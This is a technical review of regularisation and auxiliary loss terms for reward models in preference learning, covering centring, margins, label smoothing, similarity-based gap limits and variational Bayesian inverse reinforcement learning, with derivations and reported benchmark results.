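Suppose raters rank K outputs and engineers train on all the resulting pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT with K between 4 and 9. Each output appears in K − 1 pairs, so the squared pair sums add up to

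Σ_{i<j} (rᵢ + rⱼ)² = (K − 1) Σ rᵢ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} rᵢrⱼ

Squaring the total score gives (Σ rᵢ)² = Σ rᵢ² + 2 Σ_{i<j} rᵢrⱼ. The cross terms therefore equal (Σ rᵢ)² − Σ rᵢ², and substituting this gives

Σ_{i<j} (rᵢ + rⱼ)² = (K − 2) Σ rᵢ² + (Σ rᵢ)²

When K = 2, the first term vanishes, and adding the right constant to every score makes the second term zero. When K ≥ 3, the first term is a ridge penalty on the scores, and the total is zero only if every score is zero.

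Suppose three outputs have scores of 2, 0 and −2. The pair sums are also 2, 0 and −2, and their squares add up to 8. The identity gives the same total: (3 − 2) × (4 + 0 + 4) + 0² = 8. Adding a constant C to all three scores makes the total 8 + 12C², so any shift raises the penalty. Only shrinking the gaps between the scores lowers it. For example, halving the scores to 1, 0 and −1 reduces the total to 2.

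Without a penalty, fitting the scores to one rater's ranking of the three outputs makes the gaps between scores infinite. A centring weight of 0.01 gives scores of about 2.86, 0 and −2.86, and a weight of 0.1 gives 1.35, 0 and −1.35. The penalty changes the scores less when the preferences are well measured. For example, if a very large number of labels came from true scores of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, a weight of 0.01 would shrink them to 1.39, 0 and −1.39.

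Once the constant is at its best value, the average penalty per pair equals (K − 2)/K times the average squared gap. With the ridge penalty written as (λ/2)Δ², as in the previous section, a centring weight η acts like a ridge weight of 2η(K − 2)/K, which is η for four outputs.

Comparing only certain pairs can avoid this trade-off. If raters only compare the best output with each of the others, the penalty is zero when the best scores s and all the rest score −s, for any s. The penalty therefore doesn't limit the gap between the best output and the rest, though it still discourages differences among the rest. In a chain where A beats B and B beats C, zero penalty would require A and C to have equal scores, which contradicts the labels.

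Even with two outputs per prompt, centring avoids a trade-off with the preference likelihood only if the network can subtract the midpoint of every pair from its scores. A reward model scores one output at a time, so it can learn a constant for the prompt, but the midpoint also depends on which two outputs were sampled. Suppose both outputs come independently from the same language model, and their scores have variance s² around the prompt's average. After the best possible centring, (r₁ + r₂)² and (r₁ − r₂)² both average 2s², so on new pairs the centring term is on average as large as a squared penalty on the gap.

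A network can avoid this penalty by memorising its training pairs. If it relies on general features instead, it cannot avoid the penalty, and a centring weight η acts like a ridge weight of about 2η, the limit of the earlier formula as K grows. The recommended weight of 0.01 would then reduce the gap for an output that won 9 comparisons in 10 from 2.20 to about 1.84, and a weight of 0.1 to about 0.92. The effect is weaker if every pair contrasts a strong output with a weak one, because the midpoints then vary less.

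### Centring the whole batch

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, propose a looser constraint that they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR). They average all the scores in a training batch and square the result:

L = (preference loss) + λ · [(1/2B) Σ (r⁺ + r⁻)]²

The sum runs over the B pairs in the batch, and B was 128 in the experiments by Hong and colleagues. They wanted the term to reduce overfitting. The reward model's last layer multiplies a weight vector W by the hidden state h, the network's vector representation of the prompt and output. The score is the length of W, times the length of h, times the cosine of the angle between them. In trained models the length of W stayed close to its initial value of 1, so the growth in the score gaps came from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states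 of chosen and rejected outputs grew during training and varied increasingly from pair to pair. Hong and colleagues argue that this variation is the main cause of overfitting, and they show that BSR reduces the variation in the length of h.

Their explanation of why BSR does this doesn't match their formula. They describe the term as penalising extreme scores, and the gradient they print is proportional to each individual score, as it would be for a ridge penalty. Differentiating their formula instead gives the batch's average score divided by B, which is the same for every score in the batch. Scores of 10 and −10 average to zero, so together they incur no penalty.

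As written, BSR also has little effect on the constants of individual prompts. Its average over random batches is the square of the overall mean score plus 1/B times the variance of the pair midpoints. With B = 128 pairs per batch, the second part is tiny, so BSR mostly fixes one constant for the whole dataset.

The experiments still found improvements. Hong and colleagues took 51,200 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from 17 language models, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human raters. They trained on two responses per prompt and set up four tests:

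- the other two responses to the same prompts;
- new prompts, with responses from the same 17 models;
- the same prompts, with responses from four new models;
- new prompts and new models together.

The first test measures accuracy. The others measure Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Each cell gives the result for the plain preference loss, then for BSR with a weight of 0.001:

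| Reward model | Familiar prompts and models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.813 / 0.813 | 0.616 / 0.620 | 0.512 / 0.525 | 0.507 / 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.842 / 0.842 | 0.684 / 0.685 | 0.560 / 0.562 | 0.557 / 0.557 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.848 / 0.849 | 0.679 / 0.702 | 0.620 / 0.640 | 0.609 / 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.850 / 0.854 | 0.705 / 0.720 | 0.592 / 0.599 | 0.587 / 0.611 |

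BSR barely changed accuracy on familiar material and improved it somewhat on unfamiliar material, except with the 1.5B model, where the difference was negligible. The researchers trained the models with four seeds, which makes this their best-controlled evidence.

They also tried adding −log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻) to the loss. This term also fixes the zero point, since it pushes the scores of chosen outputs above zero and those of rejected outputs below, but it widens the gaps between them. It did worse than the plain loss in all 16 comparisons, so fixing the zero point is evidently not enough to produce the improvement.

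For a larger test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Skywork's preference data and evaluated it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates content from style. Stylistic cues help identify the better response in the benchmark's easy pairs, but in its hard pairs the worse response can have the more appealing style.

| BSR weight | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
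| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on hard pairs and fell by 6.5 on easy pairs, while overall accuracy stayed flat. The model seems to have relied less on style. Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs predicts almost nothing. The first row uses Skywork's published model, so other differences in training could affect that comparison. The remaining rows don't have this problem and show the same trend.

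The last step was to train policies with RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the Skywork model won 8.41% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge and corrects for response length. With BSR at 0.001, it won 9.02%. The "7% increase" in the abstract is relative. The absolute difference is 0.61 points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts. BSR had a much larger effect on length. Responses averaged 2,247 characters before reinforcement learning, 2,180 after training with the Skywork model and 1,337 with BSR.

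None of these results can come directly from the zero point. The researchers sampled two responses per prompt, so RLOO used only the difference between their scores, and any constant added to both cancelled. Accuracy on RM-Bench also depends only on score differences, so BSR must have changed the gaps between scores. The code may compute something closer to the printed gradient, which would make BSR a mild ridge penalty. Another possibility is that moving the average score changes parameters that also determine the gaps.

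### Centring when the spread of scores guides data collection

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise centring for a purpose that does depend on the additive constant in the scores. The system selects pairs of responses to label. It scores responses with an ensemble of small networks, called heads, on top of a frozen language model, and uses the standard deviation of the heads' scores to measure uncertainty. One of its selection rules, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible score gap. It calculates this gap by adding β standard deviations to one response's mean score and subtracting β standard deviations from the other's.

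The rule would count differences between the heads' constants as uncertainty. If the heads agreed exactly about every gap but their constants had a standard deviation of 2, the rule would still add 4β to every plausible gap, even though differences between the constants don't matter.

Each head therefore minimises the preference loss plus two auxiliary terms:

γ · (average of (r⁺ + r⁻)²) + ζ · ‖φ − φ₀‖²

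The first term is the centring term, with γ = 0.01. The second is an anchor, in which φ is the head's parameters and φ₀ is their random starting values. The anchor keeps the heads from all converging on the same solution, which would make the ensemble's uncertainty appear low on every input. Its weight starts at 1.0 and decays as data come in. The anchor also makes centring more necessary, because it holds each head near its random initial offset as well as its random initial score differences between responses.

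Data collected with DeltaUCB improved a reward model's RewardBench 2 score by 0.339 over the base model, compared with 0.278 for randomly chosen pairs. Melikidze and colleagues kept γ fixed throughout, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of centring. They trained the reward models for this evaluation with the plain preference loss. An alternative would be to leave out the centring term and measure the standard deviation of each head's gap, in which the constants cancel.

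### An ablation that found only a cost

The least favourable evidence comes from *BaseReward*, in which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to build reward models that judge responses about images as well as text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 comparisons with the pairwise term (r⁺ + r⁻)², varying the term's weight from 0 to 0.1. Performance generally declined as the weight rose. They trained their final model on 2.8 million comparisons with no auxiliary terms.

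This conflicts less with the results of Hong and colleagues than it first appears to, because the two terms differ in strength. If the pair midpoints have variance v and average zero, pairwise centring with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.4v to the loss. BSR with its largest weight, 0.01, adds about 0.00008v, which is roughly 5,000 times less. As shown above, strong pairwise centring can also act as a ridge penalty on the gaps, and at a weight of 0.1 that penalty is substantial, which may well explain the decline.

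Zhang and colleagues measured whether the better response scored higher, which a fixed zero point can't directly improve. Their benchmarks could therefore show harm from centring but not the benefit that Eisenstein and colleagues wanted from it. When Zhang and colleagues later combined reward models, they averaged the scores, which doesn't require a common zero point. This raised average accuracy on the multimodal benchmarks from 81.0% for the best single model to 82.6%.

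If a system needs a fixed zero point, engineers can also set it after training, as InstructGPT's developers did by adding a single constant to every score. To remove an offset that varies by prompt, they can sample a few outputs from a reference model for each prompt, score them, and subtract their average from that prompt's scores. This requires extra computation for every prompt and adds some sampling noise to the zero point, but it doesn't change the fitted differences between scores for the same prompt.

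## Terms that set the gap between two scores

Centring sets the overall level of the scores but not the gap between them, and a label that records only the winner doesn't specify that gap either. Some trainers therefore ask annotators how much better the winner is and use the answer in the loss as a margin or multiplier. Others soften every label by the same amount, or set a target gap based on how similar the two outputs are.

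### The margin loss

Meta used a margin for the reward models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators marked the response they chose as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The loss for each pair was

−log σ(Δ − m)

with a larger margin m for a stronger rating. This equals the ordinary preference loss plus an auxiliary term that is close to m when the model strongly favours the wrong output, and that falls toward zero as the gap widens in the right direction.

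Suppose a share w of people prefer the first output in a pair, and everyone states the same strength. The average loss is −w log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − w) log σ(−Δ − m), and its slope is zero when

w · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − w) · σ(m + Δ)

Without a margin, this reduces to σ(Δ) = w. With m = 1 and 70% agreement, the solution is Δ ≈ 1.43, where both sides equal 0.276. The ordinary loss would give a gap of 0.85. The model now predicts that 81% of people prefer the first output, when only 70% do. The table compares margins with label smoothing, which a later part of this section derives:

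| Share who prefer the first output | Margin 1 | Margin 3 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 91% | 58% |
| 70% | 81% | 96% | 66% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A margin inflates confidence, whereas smoothing and ridge penalties reduce it. The slope of one label's loss can't exceed 1, so the dissenters' labels, which are already steep, have less room to steepen than the majority's. At the ordinary gap of 0.85, a margin of 1 raises the slope of the dissenters' labels from 0.70 to 0.86 and the slope of the majority's labels from 0.30 to 0.54. If the labels are unanimous, the best gap is still infinite, so the margin is neither a target for the gap nor a limit on it.

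The probabilities that the loss assigns to the two possible preferences also don't add up to 1. At Δ = 0 and m = 1, σ(Δ − m) and σ(−Δ − m) are both 0.27, which leaves 0.46. That remainder could be the probability of a tie, but only if annotators could declare ties and the loss included them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that the margin loss has no model of how people assign grades of preference, so engineers must choose the margins by hand.

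Meta's researchers tried two sets of margins on their helpfulness reward model. The small set was 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings, and the large set was 3, 2, 1 and 0. These are the accuracies on held-out comparisons:

| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
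| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain is half a point at most and comes mainly from the clearest pairs. The margins also pushed the scores toward two extremes, more so with the large set, as expected from the derivation. The researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. They standardised the scores before training the policy, but this undoes only a uniform stretch.

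Meta then dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that its improvements diminished after the team scaled up its data. This is plausible because a network trained on more comparisons can learn from similar pairs how one-sided a preference is. For some prompts, Llama 3's annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave a ranking of three responses.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several other losses that widen the gap, including the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), but kept the standard preference loss. The hinge loss discards even more information than a margin. For any majority above 50%, its minimum is at Δ = m, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same gap. Lambert reports that most trainers don't use the strength of preferences and keep only the winner and the loser.

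### Multiplying the loss by the strength

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength outside the logarithm:

−m · log σ(Δ)

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The effect is the same as repeating a pair m times in the data. If every label on a pair has the same strength, m cancels and the fitted probability equals the share w, as with the ordinary loss.

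When strengths differ, the probability fitted by the scaled loss is the first output's share of the total strength. Suppose seven people find the first output slightly better, with a strength of 1, and three find the second much better, with a strength of 3. The first output has 7 points and the second has 9, so the model gives the first a 44% chance and ranks it lower, even though most people preferred it. The margin loss, with margins of 1 and 3 for the same labels, gives the first output a 79% chance. The scaled loss therefore doesn't estimate how often people prefer an output when strengths differ. A developer may want this if the seven people liked the first output's tone and the three noticed a factual error in it.

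Wang and colleagues compared the losses on 6,766 training pairs. Three to five annotators had judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. They started either from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or from a version of it that they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The scores are from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons:

| Loss | From the language model | From the ratings model |
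|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 before any of this training, and only the scaled loss improved on that score. When training started from the language model, the margin loss raised the safety score by 4.1 points but lowered the reasoning score by 3.1. The scaled loss raised the score on difficult chat comparisons by 3.2 points.

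To explain the difference, the researchers consider a pair that people rated 3 and that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 1. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, and they suggest that such a high margin loss could move the model away from predictions it already gets right. But training updates depend on the slope of the loss, and the slopes here are nearly equal, at 0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the scaled loss. The slopes differ more at wider gaps. If the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 3, the slope is 0.50 for the margin loss and 0.14 for the scaled loss. If it ranks the pair wrongly with the same gap, the slopes are 1.00 and 2.86. The margin loss therefore keeps widening gaps that are already wide, while the scaled loss concentrates on serious mistakes. RewardBench measures only which output scores higher, so a model improves on it by fixing mistakes.

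Wang and colleagues add that labelling errors should affect the scaled loss less, because annotators make more errors on slight preferences, which the loss weights least.

The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each loss but used the raw ratings of 1, 2 and 3 as margins, and Meta had found margins of that size no better on average than much smaller ones. They also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. When they trained policies directly with the three losses, the policies scored 52.8 (plain), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled) on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with uncertainties of nearly 3 points either way.

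NVIDIA nevertheless adopted the scaled loss for its next dataset, which has more than 40,000 preference comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier comparison as the reason.

The opposite result appears in work by Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The score of an output is β times the log of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. They took strengths from the numerical ratings in UltraFeedback and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with six random seeds:

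| Loss | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Wins against the plain-loss policy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 54.9% |
| Margin from the ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Scaled by the ratings | 72.1% | 53.7% |

The scaled loss was slightly more accurate than the rating-based margin but produced a worse policy. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback judged the wins, so its scores may be biased toward policies that reproduce UltraFeedback's ratings. The margin also beat scaling on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge, but by only 1.4 points. Neither loss is clearly better, and the better choice may depend on whether the goal is to rank outputs or to train a policy. The constant margin, which adds no information about individual pairs, left accuracy unchanged.

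### What a strength label measures

Strength labels and Bradley-Terry gaps measure different aspects of people's preferences. The gap reflects how many people agree on which response is better, while HelpSteer2's guidelines define strength by the kind of difference between the responses. Annotators should choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't, and "slightly better" if the responses differ only in minor points of clarity or formatting. Everyone might agree that one of two correct answers is slightly clearer, which would justify a large gap and a low strength rating. Agreement and strength often rise together, since Llama 2's annotators agreed more on pairs with more distinct responses, but treating a rating as a gap assumes that they always do.

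Annotators also use the scale differently. The raw HelpSteer2 labels had an agreement score of 0.489, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Dropping outlying judgments and contested pairs raised it to 0.878, as expected, since this filtering removes disagreement. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor most often rated one response "better" than the other, while judgments from a second contractor, which handled the multilingual data, clustered around a tie. HelpSteer3 suggests that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training is the cause, the scaled loss gives less weight to the second contractor's data because of how its annotators learned to use the scale.

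Chittepu and colleagues avoid the scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. The model's current gap on the weaker pair then serves as the margin for the stronger pair:

−log σ(Δ_strong − Δ_weak)

The researchers hold Δ_weak fixed when computing the gradient, since otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also cap Δ_weak, because margins that grew with the scores made training unstable. With randomly chosen pairs of preferences, the policy won 62.4% of comparisons with the plain-loss policy, slightly more than with margins taken from the ratings. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the judgments for a smaller set of 5,000 preferences, the win rates were 62.2% and 56.9%. The researchers tested only DPO, though the same loss applies to a reward model.

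### Label smoothing and soft labels

Label smoothing treats every recorded choice as slightly uncertain. The loss gives the chosen output a weight of 1 − ε and the rejected one a weight of ε:

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

Because log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ, this equals −log σ(Δ) + εΔ. Smoothing is therefore the preference loss plus a linear penalty on the gap, as *GRAM* (2025) points out. For a pair where a share w prefer the first output, the minimum is at

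σ(Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)w

With unanimous labels, the fitted probability is 1 − ε and the gap is ln((1 − ε)/ε), or ln 9 ≈ 2.20 when ε = 0.1. A ridge penalty on the gap with a weight of about 0.046 gives the same gap for unanimous labels and nearly the same probabilities at other values of w.

The loss on a pair can then never fall below 0.325. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that when a model was trained only on the strongest preferences with ordinary labels, the loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned superficial patterns. Softer labels kept the loss up and improved performance significantly. *GRAM*, which trains a model to read two responses and predict a label for the better one, reports that smoothing was critical, even though earlier work had found it of little use for language models.

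Smoothing limits the damage from a wrong label, but it doesn't recover the true preference rate. Suppose 90% of people prefer an output and annotators record the wrong choice 10% of the time. The recorded share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the prediction further, to 76%, because it has the same effect as a second round of 10% errors.

Smoothing adds no information about any particular pair. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) contrasts it with margins, which use outside information to adjust the size of each update, while smoothing reduces updates uniformly. Soft labels can instead vary by pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests using the share of several raters who chose an output as the label, and the best score gap then matches that share.

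Soft labels can also encode stated preference strength. *Beyond Binary Preferences* cites a scheme with target probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades, which correspond to score gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Unlike a margin, this gives each grade a finite gap, but an engineer still has to guess the probabilities. The paper's alternative is ordinal regression, which estimates the scores and the boundaries between grades together from the data.

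### Gaps from length and similarity

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, set the gap without asking annotators anything further. Their loss for each pair is

−log σ(Δ* − Δ) − log σ(Δ)

The first part of the loss penalises gaps that approach or exceed Δ*, and the second is the preference loss. The slope of the whole loss, σ(Δ − Δ*) − σ(−Δ), is zero at Δ = Δ*/2, so the gap settles there with one-sided labels, although Zhou and colleagues call Δ* a maximum. They derive the loss by multiplying the probabilities of Δ < Δ* and Δ > 0 as if these events were independent. The events are dependent, but the exact probability that both hold also peaks at Δ*/2.

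Δ* is smaller for more similar outputs:

Δ* = β₁/(s + β₂) + β₃

where s is either the shorter output's length divided by the longer one's, or a measure of the angle between the vectors that a small language model, BERT, computes for the two outputs. With the settings that worked best for length (β₁ = 10, β₂ = 0.001, β₃ = −5), two outputs of equal length have a target gap of 2.5, or a 92% preference. If one is half as long as the other, the target is 7.5, or 99.9%, which is practically no limit. The term therefore resembles label smoothing that applies mainly to outputs of similar length.

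This assumes that people have weaker preferences between similar outputs. The assumption fails for two calculations that differ in one digit. They have the same length and probably very similar vectors, so the term tightly limits their score gap, yet HelpSteer2's annotators would have rated the correct one "much better". The term doesn't limit the gap for pairs of very different lengths, so if people mostly chose the longer output in those pairs, the scores could come to depend more on length.

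Zhou and colleagues tested whether the similarity measures matter by comparing them with a constant Δ* and a random one:

| Limit on the gap | Dialogue: accuracy | Dialogue: policy wins | Summaries: accuracy | Summaries: policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 60.1% | 72.2% | 70.5% |
| Random | 54.1% | 59.8% | 71.7% | 50.5% |
| Constant | 54.4% | 60.7% | 71.7% | 52.2% |
| From length | 55.9% | 62.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
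| From vector similarity | 56.5% | 62.6% | 72.6% | 72.5% |

GPT-4 judged wins by comparing each policy's output with a reference answer. Both similarity measures beat no limit, by at most 2.5 points. It is harder to explain why the summarisation policies collapsed under a constant or random limit, since the reward models were almost as accurate as before. A constant limit acts much like label smoothing, and if the scale of the scores changed while the KL weight stayed the same, that could have disrupted policy training.

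The dialogue accuracies also come from the best of ten settings of β₁ and β₃. Nine of the ten beat the plain loss with length, but only four did with vector similarity. Zhou and colleagues say they don't know how to choose the settings for a new task and would prefer to learn the limits from data.

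## Divergence penalties toward a prior over reward functions

A reward model can give each output a distribution over plausible scores, narrow where labels are plentiful and wide where they are scarce, rather than the single score that margins and soft labels assume. The auxiliary term is then a KL divergence that penalizes these distributions for departing from a prior over the rewards. Other methods put the prior on the preference probability, as a Beta distribution, or on a hidden variable inside the network.

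### The variational objective

Let D stand for the human data and r for a reward function. Bayes' rule gives the posterior

p(r | D) = p(D | r) · p(r) / p(D)

where p(r) is the prior and p(D | r) is the likelihood of the data if r were the true reward. The denominator averages that likelihood over every possible reward function, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Variational inference avoids the problem by choosing a simpler family of distributions q(r), usually Gaussians, and looking for the member closest to the posterior. Write E_q for an average over rewards drawn from q. By the definition of the KL divergence,

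KL(q ‖ p(r | D)) = E_q[log q(r) − log p(r | D)]

Bayes' rule replaces the last logarithm:

= E_q[log q(r) − log p(r) − log p(D | r)] + log p(D)

The first two logarithms make up the divergence from q to the prior:

= KL(q ‖ p(r)) − E_q[log p(D | r)] + log p(D)

Since log p(D) doesn't depend on q, the best q is the one that maximises

E_q[log p(D | r)] − KL(q ‖ p(r))

Statisticians call this quantity the evidence lower bound, because it never exceeds log p(D). For comparisons, log p(D | r) is the sum of log σ(Δ) over the pairs. Maximising the bound therefore means minimising the usual preference loss, averaged over scores drawn from q, plus a KL penalty with weight 1.

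When the log-likelihood is summed over comparisons, the loss matches Bayes' rule only if the KL term has a weight of 1. A weight of λ has the same effect as keeping the weight at 1 and multiplying the log-likelihood by 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, each comparison counts ten times, so three wins out of three count as thirty out of thirty. If the code instead averages the log-likelihood over 50,000 comparisons, the Bayesian weight is 1/50,000, so a weight of 0.01 makes the KL term 500 times as strong as Bayes' rule prescribes.

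### The Gaussian formula

Suppose q gives a score a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, called the spread from here on, and the prior is a standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average of log q is −½ ln(2πs²) − ½, and the average of the log-prior is −½ ln(2π) − ½(m² + s²). Subtracting the second from the first gives

KL = ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

For m = 2 and s = 0.5, this is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 2.32. The mean contributes ½m² = 2, which is a ridge penalty with a weight of 1 on the score. The other 0.32 comes from the spread. This part is zero at s = 1 and grows without limit as s approaches zero, but slowly. It is 1.81 at s = 0.1 and 4.11 at s = 0.01. The s² term also penalizes very wide distributions.

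For two records from the earlier ridge example, maximising the bound numerically gives these results:

| Record | KL weight | Ridge score | Mean m | Spread s | Predicted chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 69% |
| 85 of 100 | 1 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 83% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 0.56 | 92% |

Three labels barely narrow the spread from the prior's value of 1, while a hundred cut it to about a quarter. The means are almost the same as the ridge scores, so the more elaborate objective adds little to a ridge penalty if the policy trains on the means alone. It is useful when a later step uses the spread, for instance to lower the scores of uncertain outputs or to choose which ones to label next.

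### How a wide spread lowers the predicted preference

A wider spread in the scores moves the predicted preference closer to 50%, even when the means stay the same. Suppose two outputs have mean scores 2 apart. With no spread, the model gives the higher-scoring output an 88% chance of being preferred. If each score has an independent spread of 1, averaging σ(Δ) over the possible gaps gives 82%, and a spread of 3 gives 67%. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so unusually small gaps lower the average more than unusually large ones raise it. Uncertainty about the constant C(x) has no such effect, because C(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

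The training objective averages the loss instead of the probability, which has a similar effect. In the example, if the person chose the better output, the loss is 0.13 with no spread and averages 0.24 with a spread of 1. Fitting such choices therefore narrows the distributions, while the KL term pulls their spread back toward 1.

### Learning from demonstrations

Much of the work on this objective comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations (records of what an expert did) rather than from comparisons of outputs. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced one such method, AVRIL. It assumes that the expert picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward after that action and β measures how reliably the expert picks the best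 action.

The difficulty is that Q depends on the reward through a whole planning problem. Older Bayesian methods tried thousands of candidate rewards and solved that problem again for each. AVRIL trains a single Q-network alongside the reward distribution and ties the two together. For each recorded step, with s′ and a′ as the next state and action, it maximises

log P(expert's action) − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ · log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

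The quantity in the last pair of brackets is the reward that the Q-values imply, which Hejna and Sadigh also used. The last term penalises Q-values whose implied reward is unlikely under q. Chan and van der Schaar derive this term by converting a hard limit on the mismatch into a penalty with weight λ. They show that if the mean reward equals the implied reward, the KL term becomes a squared penalty on the implied reward plus a function of the spread.

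But the soft constraint also narrows the reward distribution, because a narrow Gaussian centred on the right value gives that value a higher density. When the implied reward equals the mean exactly, the terms that involve the spread add up to a cost of

½s² − (1 − λ) ln s

which is smallest at s² = 1 − λ. The spread is then 0.71 for λ = 0.5 and 0.32 for λ = 0.9, and at λ = 1 or above it shrinks to zero. The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this formula, because every recorded step adds both terms. A mismatch between the implied reward and the mean would widen the distribution somewhat, but λ has far more control over the reported uncertainty than it should.

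AVRIL nevertheless imitates well. On intensive-care records, it predicted doctors' daily decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods Chan and van der Schaar compared, both for ventilation alone and for the two treatments together. The learned reward for ventilating an otherwise average patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average. This is medically sensible, although the records contain no true reward to check it against.

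Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, checked the uncertainty directly. They created 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, generated five short demonstrations in each, and drew 5,000 samples from the true posterior with a slow but accurate method called ValueWalk. They chose AVRIL's λ to match the true posterior as closely as possible on ten separate gridworlds. Their own method is QVIRL, and the returns are on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy gets 100:

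| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return of the policy for the mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

Roughly half of the true rewards fell outside AVRIL's 90% intervals, and its policy did worse than a random one. Bajgar and colleagues report that AVRIL's distribution reverts to the prior when λ is too low and collapses toward a single value when λ is too high, as expected from the formula above. They attribute AVRIL's failures to its single Q-function, which ties the reward to one best policy even though the true posterior allows for many.

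QVIRL learns a distribution over Q-values, including how they vary together, and derives the reward distribution from it. The reward of a step is its Q-value minus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. The highest of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so the method uses an approximation from 1961 that combines the variables two at a time and matches the mean and variance at each stage. The KL term compares the resulting reward distribution with the prior.

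QVIRL also has to approximate the likelihood. With two actions and β = 1, the approximation is σ(Δ/√(1 + 3v/π²)), where Δ is now the average gap between the Q-values and v is the variance of that gap. For the scores in the example above, this gives 83% and 69% instead of the exact 82% and 67%. QVIRL's objective only resembles the evidence lower bound, because QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average probability rather than the average of the log probability.

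In small gridworlds, QVIRL computes the KL term over all states and needs no extra weight. Larger problems have too many states for this, so QVIRL computes the term on small batches, divides it by the number of points and multiplies it by a tunable λ. The paper acknowledges that this loses the balance that Bayes' rule would set. It also recommends including transitions from outside the demonstrations, for example from the policy in training, because the method learns a distribution only where it has data. Reward models have the same problem, since a KL term on the training outputs does not directly constrain the spread for the unfamiliar outputs that a policy produces later.

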